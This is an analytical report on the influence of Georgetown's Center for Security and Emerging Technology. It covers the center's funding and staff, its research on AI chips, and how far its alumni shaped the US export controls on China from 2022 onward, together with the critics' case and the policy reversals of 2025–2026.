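# The influence and track record of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

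## What CSET is and how its influence can be judged

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that studies how new technologies, above all artificial intelligence, affect national and international security. It opened in January 2019 within the School of Foreign Service, with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. People who follow AI policy often name CSET among the most influential organisations in the field, mainly because its researchers argued early for controlling advanced chips and several then joined the Biden White House, which cut China off from many of those chips in October 2022.

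CSET's founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, gives the fullest account of why he got the money. Open Philanthropy expected governments to act on AI more and more often, and it wanted the officials involved to have good advice. It also thought that national security officials were "often overly focused on technological superiority", and that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make accidents and arms races more likely. Critics have since accused CSET of feeding the kind of rivalry that Open Philanthropy feared.

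Open Philanthropy also worried that attention from Washington might bring regulation too soon, and that its grant depended so heavily on Matheny that it would have to reconsider if he left. Matheny left in 2021, and Dewey Murdick, a data scientist who had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, took over. Open Philanthropy kept funding CSET, giving $8 million in January 2021 and another $38.9 million that August, which brought its three grants to about $102 million. Helen Toner, the third director, was on the founding team and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. She is also a former board member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. She became interim director in September 2025 and is now the permanent director.

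The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025* that the 2021 money was meant to last through 2025. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists two donors of $1 million or more, an individual named Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the Hewlett Foundation are in the band below, Apple and the defence contractor Leidos are lower down, and the chip designer Nvidia is in the lowest band, under $15,000. Open Philanthropy is not among the year's donors, though it still heads the all-time list in CSET's *Funding Policy*. Counting each donor at the bottom of their band gives a total of about $2.4 million for 2025, while the founding grant alone averaged $11 million a year. The real total could be much higher because the top band has no ceiling, and CSET may still be spending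 older grants.

CSET's staff has shrunk somewhat from its peak. CSET (2023) reported 63 full-time employees in its annual report for that year. CSET's *Our Team* now lists 49, plus seven non-resident fellows and affiliates.

CSET writes reports and short explainers, briefs officials, testifies to Congress and builds public datasets, such as a map of the world's scientific research and a guide to the chip supply chain. It also translates foreign documents, mostly Chinese. By the end of 2023 it had translated 510 and put 192 of them online, including China's 14th Five-Year Plan. For 2023, CSET listed more than 50 reports, more than 300 briefings and eight testimonies. For 2024, CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists "over 80 pieces of analysis", while a fundraising post by CSET (2024) lists 93 publications and 200 briefings. The 2025 annual report gives no totals.

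Most of this work is on subjects other than chips. A large part examines where AI talent comes from and how immigration rules help or hinder American firms. CSET researchers surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and concluded that "the main resource is the human", which is somewhat at odds with the center's reputation for stressing hardware. Another part follows the Chinese military. In 2025 CSET published an analysis of nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the People's Liberation Army. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Toner said that the largest contracts went to state-owned companies, but most contracts went to private firms and universities. A separate project, CyberAI, which received $3 million through the Hewlett Foundation's 2022 grant *Georgetown University*, covers the use of AI in hacking and the weaknesses of AI systems. It has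 also covered propaganda. In October 2021, a year before ChatGPT, CSET held a workshop with OpenAI and Stanford on language models as tools of disinformation.

### Chips and export controls

CSET's reputation still rests on its work on chips. The argument about them starts from what AI developers need: algorithms, data to train them on, and computing power (compute) to do the training. Algorithms and data are information, which is easy to copy, but compute comes from chips, physical objects that a customs officer can, at least in principle, stop at a border.

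Training a large AI model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times, so it requires specialized chips that do much of this work in parallel rather than ordinary processors. CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 paper by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, defines AI chips as those that sacrifice speed and efficiency on other calculations to gain them on the ones AI requires. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best-known kind, and Google designs its own.

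*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, lists three steps in making an AI chip: design, fabrication and packaging. Different companies usually handle each step. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates them. TSMC depends on chipmaking equipment from a handful of firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. One of them, the Dutch company ASML, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. A step with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because the suppliers' governments can cut off a customer and leave it with no alternative. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) judged that China was in this position, unable to produce advanced semiconductors independently.

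Governments use export controls to legally cut off a foreign buyer's access to goods. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods need a licence for which destinations. A company that wants to ship a listed chip to China must apply for a licence, and the policy for reviewing applications can matter as much as the list itself. Under a "presumption of denial", the bureau refuses unless the applicant can show good reason for an exception, while under "case-by-case review" it may well approve. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a 25% payment to the government. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the bureau carried this out in January 2026 by moving certain chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though they still needed a licence.

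Ordinary export controls cover only goods that leave the United States or contain enough American content, so they can miss chips made in Taiwan. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a Taiwanese manufacturer. Nothing crosses an American border, but the factory almost certainly uses American machines or software. The foreign direct product rule lets Washington demand a licence for goods made abroad with such technology. Allies do not always like this. *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, by the policy consultancy Capstone, describes a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, that would use the same rule to push allied countries into matching American controls on chipmaking equipment.

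### Four kinds of evidence

A think tank's influence on policy can rarely be traced directly, so people who credit CSET with influence tend to rely on four things: how much work it did, who cited it, where its staff went, and whether policy later matched its advice.

Activity counts are the easiest evidence of CSET's influence to find, and the weakest. Three hundred briefings in a year are good evidence that officials were willing to give CSET their time, but not that the briefings changed anyone's opinion. CSET reports these numbers itself, and what they include changes from year to year. The "100+" analyses for 2023 include blog posts and translations as well as full reports.

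Citations are stronger evidence of influence, because people outside CSET usually write them. According to CSET, the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Congressional Research Service and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had all cited its research by 2021. Congress created the NSCAI, which gave its final report that year. A citation shows that a drafter had the paper and found it useful, but the paper may have supplied only a statistic or support for a conclusion the drafter had already reached. The NSCAI's citations also weren't entirely an outsider's, because Matheny was one of its commissioners when he founded CSET.

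Citations can also miss real influence. Toner told ChinaTalk that officials value CSET's work partly because it is public, so they can easily share a link, which they can't do with a classified report. Sharing a link by email doesn't create a citation. She also recalled an agency telling CSET that one of the center's explainers had directly influenced its choice of terms for an important policy document. That is better evidence than a citation because it comes from the people who made the decision, but it would be stronger if the agency were named and had said so publicly.

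CSET aimed from the start to place people in government. Open Philanthropy's grant page listed preparing staff for "key roles within the policy community" as one of the goals, and by 2021 former staff were working at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress. People in such jobs can influence decisions more directly than a report can, but their appointments don't show how much CSET contributed to what they then did. CSET recruited heavily from government. Matheny and lead analyst William Hannas, a former CIA officer, came from the intelligence services, and founding senior fellow Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon. Some of these people would probably have held senior posts and similar views without CSET.

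The match between advice and policy is the most tempting of the four kinds of evidence, and CSET's work on outbound investment is a fair test. In a February 2023 paper, Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong identified more than 160 American investors in Chinese AI companies. That August, President Biden signed an order restricting such investment. In its annual report for the year, CSET claims only that the order "reflected some of the same policies" that the paper had recommended. But by CSET's own account the paper came out at the height of the debate in Washington, so the idea was already under discussion. Toner makes a narrower and more convincing claim, about the policy's details rather than its origin. She says CSET worked closely with the administration on how to implement the controls and what data it would need.

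A match between CSET's advice and later policy is stronger evidence of influence when the advice was specific, came before the idea was popular, and had few other advocates. The evidence is strongest when an official involved in the decision confirms that the paper led to the rule. Even then, there is no way to test what the government would have done without the paper. Even a perfect match would not show that the policy was a good one.

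CSET's account of its own role also makes its influence harder to judge. Its funding policy states that "We do not advocate for policies", but allows publications to include researchers' assessments of actions that would promote security. Toner describes seeking out the relevant policymakers and working with their teams on legislation. None of this is improper, and most think tanks do the same. But it allows CSET to claim a policy as a success without having formally campaigned for it, or to disown the policy.

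### Who is doing the judging

Nearly everyone who assesses CSET has a stake in the answer. Much of the praise comes from CSET itself or from its funder, Open Philanthropy, which sent its page on the founding grant to CSET staff for review before publishing it. Many of the AI safety researchers with opinions about the center work at organisations that Open Philanthropy also funds, or belong to effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good per unit of money or effort, which Open Philanthropy grew out of. Some of these researchers have worked at CSET. Journalists can be partial too. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Toner for ChinaTalk, reminded her that he had given CSET the only "Think Tank of the Year" award his publication has ever made.

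The critics have interests as well. Companies that lose Chinese sales to export controls have a commercial reason to call the controls a failure and the research behind them naive. Other critics object to the funder's network itself, and CSET received one of the funder's largest grants. Nvidia has lobbied against chip controls for years, but it also gave CSET a small donation in 2025.

People with these ties can still be right, but praise from ten admirers who share a funder is weaker evidence than praise from ten independent sources, and a concession from an opponent carries more weight. The best sources would be the officials who wrote the rules, but even they can be close to CSET. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department under secretary who oversaw the Bureau of Industry and Security when it issued the October 2022 controls, joined CSET's new advisory board in 2025.

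## CSET's part in making chips central to US strategy

The case that CSET shaped American chip policy is simple. From 2019 to early 2021, its researchers argued that the United States and its allies could use the chip supply chain to limit what China did with AI. At least four of them then took jobs in the White House, where they helped prepare the October 2022 export controls. Officials who worked there at the time confirm most of this. But the government restricted both chips and the machines that make them, while CSET's main papers on chips had recommended withholding the machines and continuing to sell China most chips.

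### What CSET recommended

Ben Buchanan, a CSET scholar, set out the general argument in CSET's 2020 paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. He called data, algorithms and compute the AI triad. Computer scientists had long divided the field this way, as Buchanan acknowledged, but he wanted to bring the idea to security policymakers. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in Foreign Affairs, he argued that policymakers focused on data and algorithms, where China did well, and neglected compute, which he called "a powerful point of leverage between nations".

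Using that leverage requires choosing what to restrict, and CSET took a position on this in January 2019, the month it opened. In a 10 January reply to the Commerce Department's request for comments on controlling emerging technologies, Matheny (2019) advised against most controls on AI software because it is easy to copy and hard to define in law. He also thought AI chips were "not currently desirable points of export control", because China would respond by making its own. He considered chipmaking equipment a much better target because firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made about 94% of it, and the machines were too large and fragile to smuggle easily.

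Matheny used a Chinese supercomputer, the Sunway TaihuLight, as his evidence on chips. When the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, China used processors of its own design, and the TaihuLight became the fastest computer in the world. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and the Chinese chip industry gained the money and the experience.

Carrick Flynn used the same example in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), noting that China might have made the replacement processors with imported equipment. He concluded that chip controls would work only if equipment controls came first, and would otherwise help China build its own industry. Until then, he supported only narrow chip controls aimed at particular buyers, such as the military, or particular uses, such as surveillance.

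Two months later, in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stop licensing machines that could make chips with transistors of 45 nanometres or less, a size that first reached mass production in 2007. They estimated that China's share of world chipmaking capacity would then fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% if more advanced chips counted for more. The estimates assume that China would lose all its capacity at 45 nanometres and below as its existing machines wore out, which depends on China failing to build replacements. Khan and Flynn also wanted the allies to keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial purposes. This would leave Chinese factories less of a market to take over, and China would be easier to influence if it still bought its best chips abroad.

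Khan expanded the plan in January 2021 in CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. He recommended a presumption of denial for advanced chipmaking equipment and for some of the materials and software that advanced factories need. But he advised the allies to "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses". He was also willing to offer looser export controls in trade talks if China cut its chip subsidies.

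In March 2021, Khan testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China* (Khan, 2021), he asked senators to fund chip factories in the US, admit more foreign scientists and work with allies to tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment. He did not ask for a general ban on selling AI chips to China.

### From CSET to the White House

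Two detailed accounts describe what happened next. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a history of the administration's China policy, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2026. Reporters at The Wire China, a news magazine, spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025.

Former CSET staff are central to both accounts. Matheny became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, with a role in both the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, became the NSC's senior director for technology. Buchanan and Khan joined the administration too. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the controls, and one from the Commerce Department recalled that he "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in".

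The group already had instructions during Biden's transition to start on equipment controls. Chhabra and Chris McGuire, who had come from the NSCAI, led the work of identifying effective chokepoints and the laws the government could use. By the summer of 2021 the NSC's technology team had put its approach into an internal strategy paper, which the administration's most senior national security officials approved. A first plan for the controls was ready by the end of the year, and at a Christmas party Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, reportedly asked why the United States shouldn't do the same to Russia, which was massing troops on Ukraine's border.

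During this work the plan grew to cover AI chips as well as equipment, and it used the foreign direct product rule to stop companies in other countries from supplying the chips instead. According to the Carnegie Endowment, NSC officials believed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with compute, so a small restriction early on would have a large effect later. They also replaced the older goal of keeping China two generations behind in chips with that of getting the largest lead they could, because China could combine many older chips to match the power of fewer new ones.

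The Treasury Department objected. Its leaders wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for as long as possible. They argued that if Washington cut off the best chips, China would build its own industry and end up about as capable but less dependent. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, leaned toward Treasury's view, and Nvidia and other chipmakers lobbied hard against the controls. The NSC answered that China was already trying to replace American technology and would use American chips to strengthen its military in the meantime. Biden agreed with the NSC.

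Treasury's warning was much like the one Matheny had given the Commerce Department in 2019, but he and his former colleagues had since joined a White House that rejected it. The two positions can be reconciled, because Flynn had objected to controlling chips without controlling equipment first, and the October 2022 controls did both at once. The United States had also already persuaded the Netherlands to withhold ASML's most advanced machines. The controls are harder to reconcile with Khan's January 2021 advice to keep selling chips for commercial use.

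They also departed from CSET's advice to act with allies. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands were moving slowly, so the White House went ahead without the two countries. "We were willing to go this alone as a down payment", Estevez said that month. In January 2023, both agreed to follow.

The government may have restricted chipmaking equipment less than CSET wanted. A person familiar with the talks told The Wire China that the toolmakers had persuaded officials to write narrowly targeted rules and had kept doing "a ton of business in China". Under Khan and Flynn's plan, many of those Chinese customers would eventually have had to close.

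The ban on AI chips was the part that surprised people. Doug O'Laughlin, president of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, called it "a strangling". *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the October 2022 controls as a reversal of nearly 30 years of trade policy. The Wire China credits CSET's scholars with calling for controls on both chips and equipment, which makes their advice sound closer to the final policy than it was. Khan and Flynn wanted to restrict chips only for particular buyers and uses.

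### Who else pushed for the controls

The first Trump administration had already put many of the legal tools in place. In 2019 it barred American companies from supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, without a licence. Many suppliers shipped from abroad instead, so in 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It also restricted sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government over ASML's machines. Khan and Flynn praised the Dutch decision that followed as a "commendable start" to their own plan. Matheny's letter came before all of this, so CSET didn't take the idea of equipment controls from the Huawei campaign. But the campaign showed officials that they could apply US rules to foreign factories. McGuire later said that "the Trump administration demonstrated we had the regulatory tools".

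The NSCAI's final report in 2021, which ran to about 750 pages, also recommended export controls on China. According to the law firm MassPoint PLLC, the commission particularly emphasized chipmaking equipment, as CSET did. The two bodies' influence is hard to separate, since Matheny was a commissioner and McGuire, the NSCAI's research director, later worked with Chhabra at the NSC.

The Pentagon worried that the Chinese military was catching up and wanted to deny it the most advanced chips. Sullivan backed the plan from the start. Biden told his team to keep the chip controls narrow and to "use a scalpel", but his instruction on economic competition with China in general was "Go for the jugular". Neither account shows whether the early order to work on equipment controls came about because Biden's advisers had read CSET's work and found it convincing, or because they already wanted such controls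 and hired people who knew how to write them.

The Taiwan crisis of August 2022 affected only the timing of the chip controls. China fired missiles and sent warships around the island after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited on 2 August. Later that month the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its two best AI chips to China, and the full controls followed on 7 October. One official told Chivvis and Hsia that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". But the first plan was ready by late 2021, and The Wire China reports that Biden had approved the controls by early 2022.

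Gregory Allen, who studies chip controls at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Wire China that CSET and the NSCAI were "the two most influential" institutions outside government in thinking through the possible policies. His view carries some weight because his own think tank competes with CSET for officials' attention. But he was comparing CSET with other outside institutions, not with the officials who made the decisions. Most of the other evidence comes from those officials. Chivvis and Hsia warn that their interviewees' accounts may include "self-aggrandizements", and they thank Chhabra, McGuire and Sullivan in their acknowledgements.

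Some tightening of equipment controls would probably have come without CSET, since the Trump administration had already begun it and the NSCAI wanted more. CSET's clearer contribution was a group of people who had spent two years studying the supply chain and could start work on their first day in government. The ban on AI chips owes more to decisions those people and their superiors made in office than to Khan's or Flynn's papers.

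### How the argument about compute has held up

The ban makes sense only if compute has a large effect on who leads in AI, and some CSET researchers questioned how long that would last. In January 2022, nine months before the controls, Lohn and Musser argued in *AI and Compute* that developers could not keep increasing compute at the rate of the previous decade.

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used to train the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days, each of which is a thousand trillion calculations a second for a day, or about a year's work for a laptop. GPT-3, the text generator OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days to train. At around $450 each on Google's chips, that came to at least $1.65 million. If the trend had continued, the largest model at the end of 2021 would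 have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost over $450 million. By June 2026, a single model would have cost more than the US economy produces in a year.

Even if the compute a dollar could buy doubled every two years, the cost would still have passed US GDP by May 2027. Lohn and Musser also pointed to the limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many of them. They expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest. If progress then came to depend more on better algorithms, they wrote, governments should focus on attracting talented researchers "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power".

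Lohn and Musser were right that the trend couldn't last. At the prices they assumed, it implied that training a single model would cost more than $450 billion by October 2024, and no developer has spent anything close to that. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* found that compute for the largest models grew steeply through most of the 2010s but seemed to be growing more slowly by the start of the 2020s. Lohn and Musser's forecast that researchers would turn to systems built for specific applications has held up less well, since the best-known systems, such as ChatGPT, are general-purpose.

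In April 2023, six months after the controls, Musser and four colleagues published a CSET survey of AI researchers that raised a different doubt. *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*, CSET's summary of this and related work, concluded that compute "isn't the all-purpose lever that many policymakers wish it were". Talent was probably a bigger constraint for most AI researchers.

The survey is weaker evidence about export controls than it may seem, because most AI researchers don't train the largest models, and the controls matter most to the few companies that do. People who can rent all the chips they need are also likely to say that good colleagues are harder to find, but might answer differently if a foreign government cut off their supply.

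Chips still matter when growth in compute slows, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments that run on chips. A country short of chips could fall behind in research even if no single model took much compute to train. But algorithms are much easier to copy than chips, so China could benefit from some American advances without running all the experiments itself.

Opinion outside CSET is divided on how lasting the US advantage in chips is. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, calls compute "China's principal chokepoint in the AI race", while Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says it is outdated to see American chips as a permanent chokepoint. The two partly agree, because Hudson also expects the advantage to last only if the United States and its allies protect it. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* in late 2025,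 Buchanan said that a lead in compute gives the United States time but doesn't make it safe, and that the lead will disappear unless the country also builds enough power plants and enforces its export rules.

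## Whether CSET's work sharpened rivalry with China

The most direct attack on CSET came from Jacob Davis, a writer for the American socialist magazine Jacobin. His May 2023 article there, *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, argued that longtermists, who think protecting the far future is among the most important moral aims, were "key players" in President Biden's decision to restrict chip exports. Davis thought they wanted the controls because they feared advanced AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. The next year, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, he singled out CSET, writing that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by the center. He stressed its ties to effective altruism and its money from Open Philanthropy.

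Transformer, a news site about AI, made a broader charge in 2026. Its article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names CSET, the think tank RAND and Eric Schmidt among those who appear to have shaped Biden's strategy of containing China. On this account, officials came to believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human abilities, would permanently dominate the other, so they restricted China's access to chips to hold it back. Most of the article concerns companies such as Palantir and OpenAI, which it accuses of using fear of China to win contracts or avoid regulation. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder, so its criticism of CSET goes against its own funding ties.

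These critics make three claims that need separate evidence: that CSET promoted the idea that the US is in a technology race with China, that the policies it favoured raised tension between the two countries, and that those policies failed.

### What CSET wrote about China

Much of CSET's work treats China as a rival. In papers on chips, its researchers looked for ways to keep China dependent on democracies, and they have also tracked the Chinese military's AI contracts and state support for Chinese biotechnology firms. A congressional aide who read only these papers would probably conclude that the United States should hold China back.

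But the chip papers don't fit the race that Transformer describes. Khan and Flynn recommended selling China AI chips for commercial use, and Khan later suggested relaxing export controls in return for lower subsidies. Someone who expected the first country with AGI to dominate forever would probably not have recommended either. By Transformer's own account, talk of imminent AGI and a decisive advantage caught on in Washington after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, almost two years after Khan published his main report.

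Helen Toner has argued against one of the most common uses of race framing, which is to oppose AI regulation. In June 2023, while working at CSET, she wrote *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* for Foreign Affairs with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding. They argued that Chinese language models were well behind American ones, so the United States could regulate AI without handing China the lead. A year later, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Toner, Xiao and Ding had already answered that argument, but their answer is harder to defend now because by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind the best American ones.

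CSET's translations also help readers use Chinese sources to check the claim that the US and China are in an AI race. Transformer complains that Washington rarely looks at China's actual plans, and notes that the country's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy.

The better evidence that CSET sharpened rivalry with China concerns its alumni. According to the Carnegie Endowment, many of Biden's top technology advisers had developed their thinking at CSET and similar institutes, and Biden officials described the restrictions as essential to winning the race to AGI. Transformer also relies on these careers and quotes nothing that CSET published. Critics can fairly say that people from CSET helped run a policy that the White House saw as a race, but they have much less basis for saying that officials learned to see it that way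 from CSET's papers.

### Tension with Beijing

Chivvis and Hsia write that the NSC staff who designed the controls expected them to further strain an already troubled relationship with China, but thought that slowing its technology was worth the diplomatic damage. One effective altruist who rejected most of Davis's first article agreed with him that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls and that they had increased tension.

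The controls' own effect is harder to judge because relations were already so bad. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, almost all communication between American and Chinese officials stopped. By October the two governments had three serious disputes, over Taiwan, the controls and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Yet Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali on 14 November, less than six weeks after the controls came out. They talked for over three hours and set up a channel between Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. The Carnegie Endowment considers that channel critical to steadying the relationship over the next two years.

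The next breakdown, in February 2023, was over a Chinese balloon that drifted across the United States. The presidents met again that November, a month after Washington had tightened the chip controls. In November 2024 they agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The controls evidently didn't stop the two governments from talking, even about the dangers of AI. But Chivvis and Hsia interviewed only American officials and warn that they had limited means of judging how Beijing reacted.

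China's economic retaliation is a clearer harm. The Wire China reports that the controls set off a cycle in which China restricted American access to more and more critical minerals and rare earths. *Where the Chips Fall*, a CSIS paper by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, also describes Beijing as moving from restraint to active countermeasures, including mineral restrictions and an investigation of an old Nvidia takeover. In May 2025, Washington restricted chip-design software after China suspended rare earth exports, then lifted the restriction in July after Beijing agreed to resume some of them. Trump's tariffs were also part of that dispute, so the 2022 controls were not its only cause.

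Beijing might have objected just as strongly to CSET's own plan. Khan and Flynn proposed a limit of 45 nanometres for equipment, while the limit in the October 2022 controls was 14 or 16 nanometres for the most common kind of advanced chip. CSET's plan would therefore have affected many more Chinese factories.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Chinese officials announced in May 2023 that they would cut off some foreign access to public information because of studies by CSET and other think tanks. That makes China harder to study for everyone, including researchers who want to correct exaggerated fears. CSET still published its study of Chinese military contracts in 2025, so it hadn't lost all its sources.

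In 2024 a CSET paper led to threats of a lawsuit. Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence official, had written about the Chinese state's support for BGI, a genomics company that the US government calls a "Chinese military company". CSET published the paper in May, around the time she left the center. In June and July, BGI and a related firm, MGI, sent her letters through prominent American law firms. Chinascope reports that the letters accused her of defamation and demanded that she and Georgetown retract the paper and stop related research.

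Georgetown initially refused to cover Puglisi's costs if she were sued. That September, Puglisi (2024) told a House committee about the threats and complained that the university had not supported her. She also said a Georgetown administrator had given her email address to a Chinese official, according to National Review's *Ex-Georgetown Researcher Claims School Has Withheld Support amid Chinese Biotech Firm's Threats* (2024). Neither company had sued her by then. She took the university's behaviour as a sign of Chinese "elite capture" of American institutions, which is roughly the opposite of Jacobin's accusation against CSET.

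The letters are weak evidence that CSET was unusually hostile, since Chinese companies have threatened other researchers too. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China companies reportedly use defamation lawsuits to silence foreign research institutes* describes a similar demand that the drone maker Autel Robotics made of Eric Sayers of the American Enterprise Institute and later dropped. But the hearing shows how politicians can make CSET's findings harsher. In CSET's *US rivalry with China expands to biotech*, Puglisi complained of "unfair competition". In the transcript from the House China Select Committee, a speaker praised her for exposing BGI's "truly evil work".

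### Whether the controls failed

Davis called the controls a failure when they were seven months old. He also said they had damaged chip supply around the world, blaming them for both a shortage and a glut. Effective altruists who replied to him pointed out that China had perhaps a tenth of the chip market and that the controls didn't limit production anywhere else. Most chip factories had spare capacity at the time because demand was weak. Profits were falling at memory makers such as Samsung, but such slumps are regular in their industry. The replies were right about supply chains, but May 2023 was too early to know whether the controls would slow Chinese AI.

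The rules had large gaps. They limited both a chip's processing power and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections and sold those to China until Washington banned them in October 2023. The limits on chipmaking equipment had gaps too. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, well past the threshold in the rules. SMIC had made it on older machines by printing each complex pattern in several simpler steps. CSIS also describes an advanced SMIC factory connected by an overhead track to an older one under looser restrictions, so that silicon wafers could move between them.

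Smuggling has been a bigger problem. Data from the consultancy SemiAnalysis suggest that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, enough power to run roughly a million H100s, have reached China (summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require companies that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations (Stepansky, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026).

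China's demand for smuggled chips also suggests that its own industry couldn't supply enough. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year. But the Trump administration didn't agree on the numbers. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, thought Biden's officials had underestimated Chinese production.

*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a 2025 paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, makes the fullest case that the controls backfired. It argues that shutting American firms out of China gave Chinese companies a reason to replace them and a market to sell to. Huawei, whose AI chips TSMC used to make, moved production to China after the US restrictions and was about to release a chip that analysts expected to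 match the H100 for 60 to 70% of the price. Treasury officials had predicted something similar inside the Biden administration, and Nvidia says the controls "enriched Huawei" without any benefit to the United States.

ITIF's own figures weaken this argument. China set up state chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, so it was trying to replace foreign chips long before the October 2022 controls. Its third fund, in 2024, was much larger at 344 billion yuan, which is consistent with the controls having sped up that effort. But even if Huawei had matched the H100 in 2025, it would only have caught up with a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Nvidia also didn't lose its Chinese business right away. Its revenue there almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its sales fell from 21% to 13%.

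Supporters answer that the controls slowed China down. CSET and the NSCAI had concluded that China would struggle to replace foreign chips because it lacked the expertise to build the machines that make them. ITIF, one of the chip ban's sharpest critics, agrees with CSET on this point and wants to keep the equipment controls, arguing that it's "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Matheny had given the Commerce Department much the same advice in 2019, so ITIF's position is close to CSET's original one.

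The small gap between Chinese and American models could mean that the controls hardly worked, or that without them China would have caught up. Chinese companies have trained models on chips they bought legally, smuggled or rented abroad, so nobody has seen what they would do under properly enforced controls. The controls may also have affected China's goals. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less money, it wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on compute and AGI. If so, China's limited interest in an AGI race is partly a result of the controls, and critics can't simply use it as proof that the controls were unnecessary.

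### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Trump's second administration first tightened the chip controls and then began to sell exemptions. In April 2025 it banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules. By August it had agreed to allow the sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue. It also closed the NSC directorate that had driven the controls under Biden, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lost at least 30% of the staff working on export policy and licences. When Trump said he might also allow a cut-down version of Nvidia's next chip, Khan told The Wire China that unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

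Allowing sales of the more powerful H200 tested the Treasury's old argument that continuing to sell to China would keep it dependent on American technology. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce that dependence, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, three times Lutnick's estimate of what China could make in a year. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter, but said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them.

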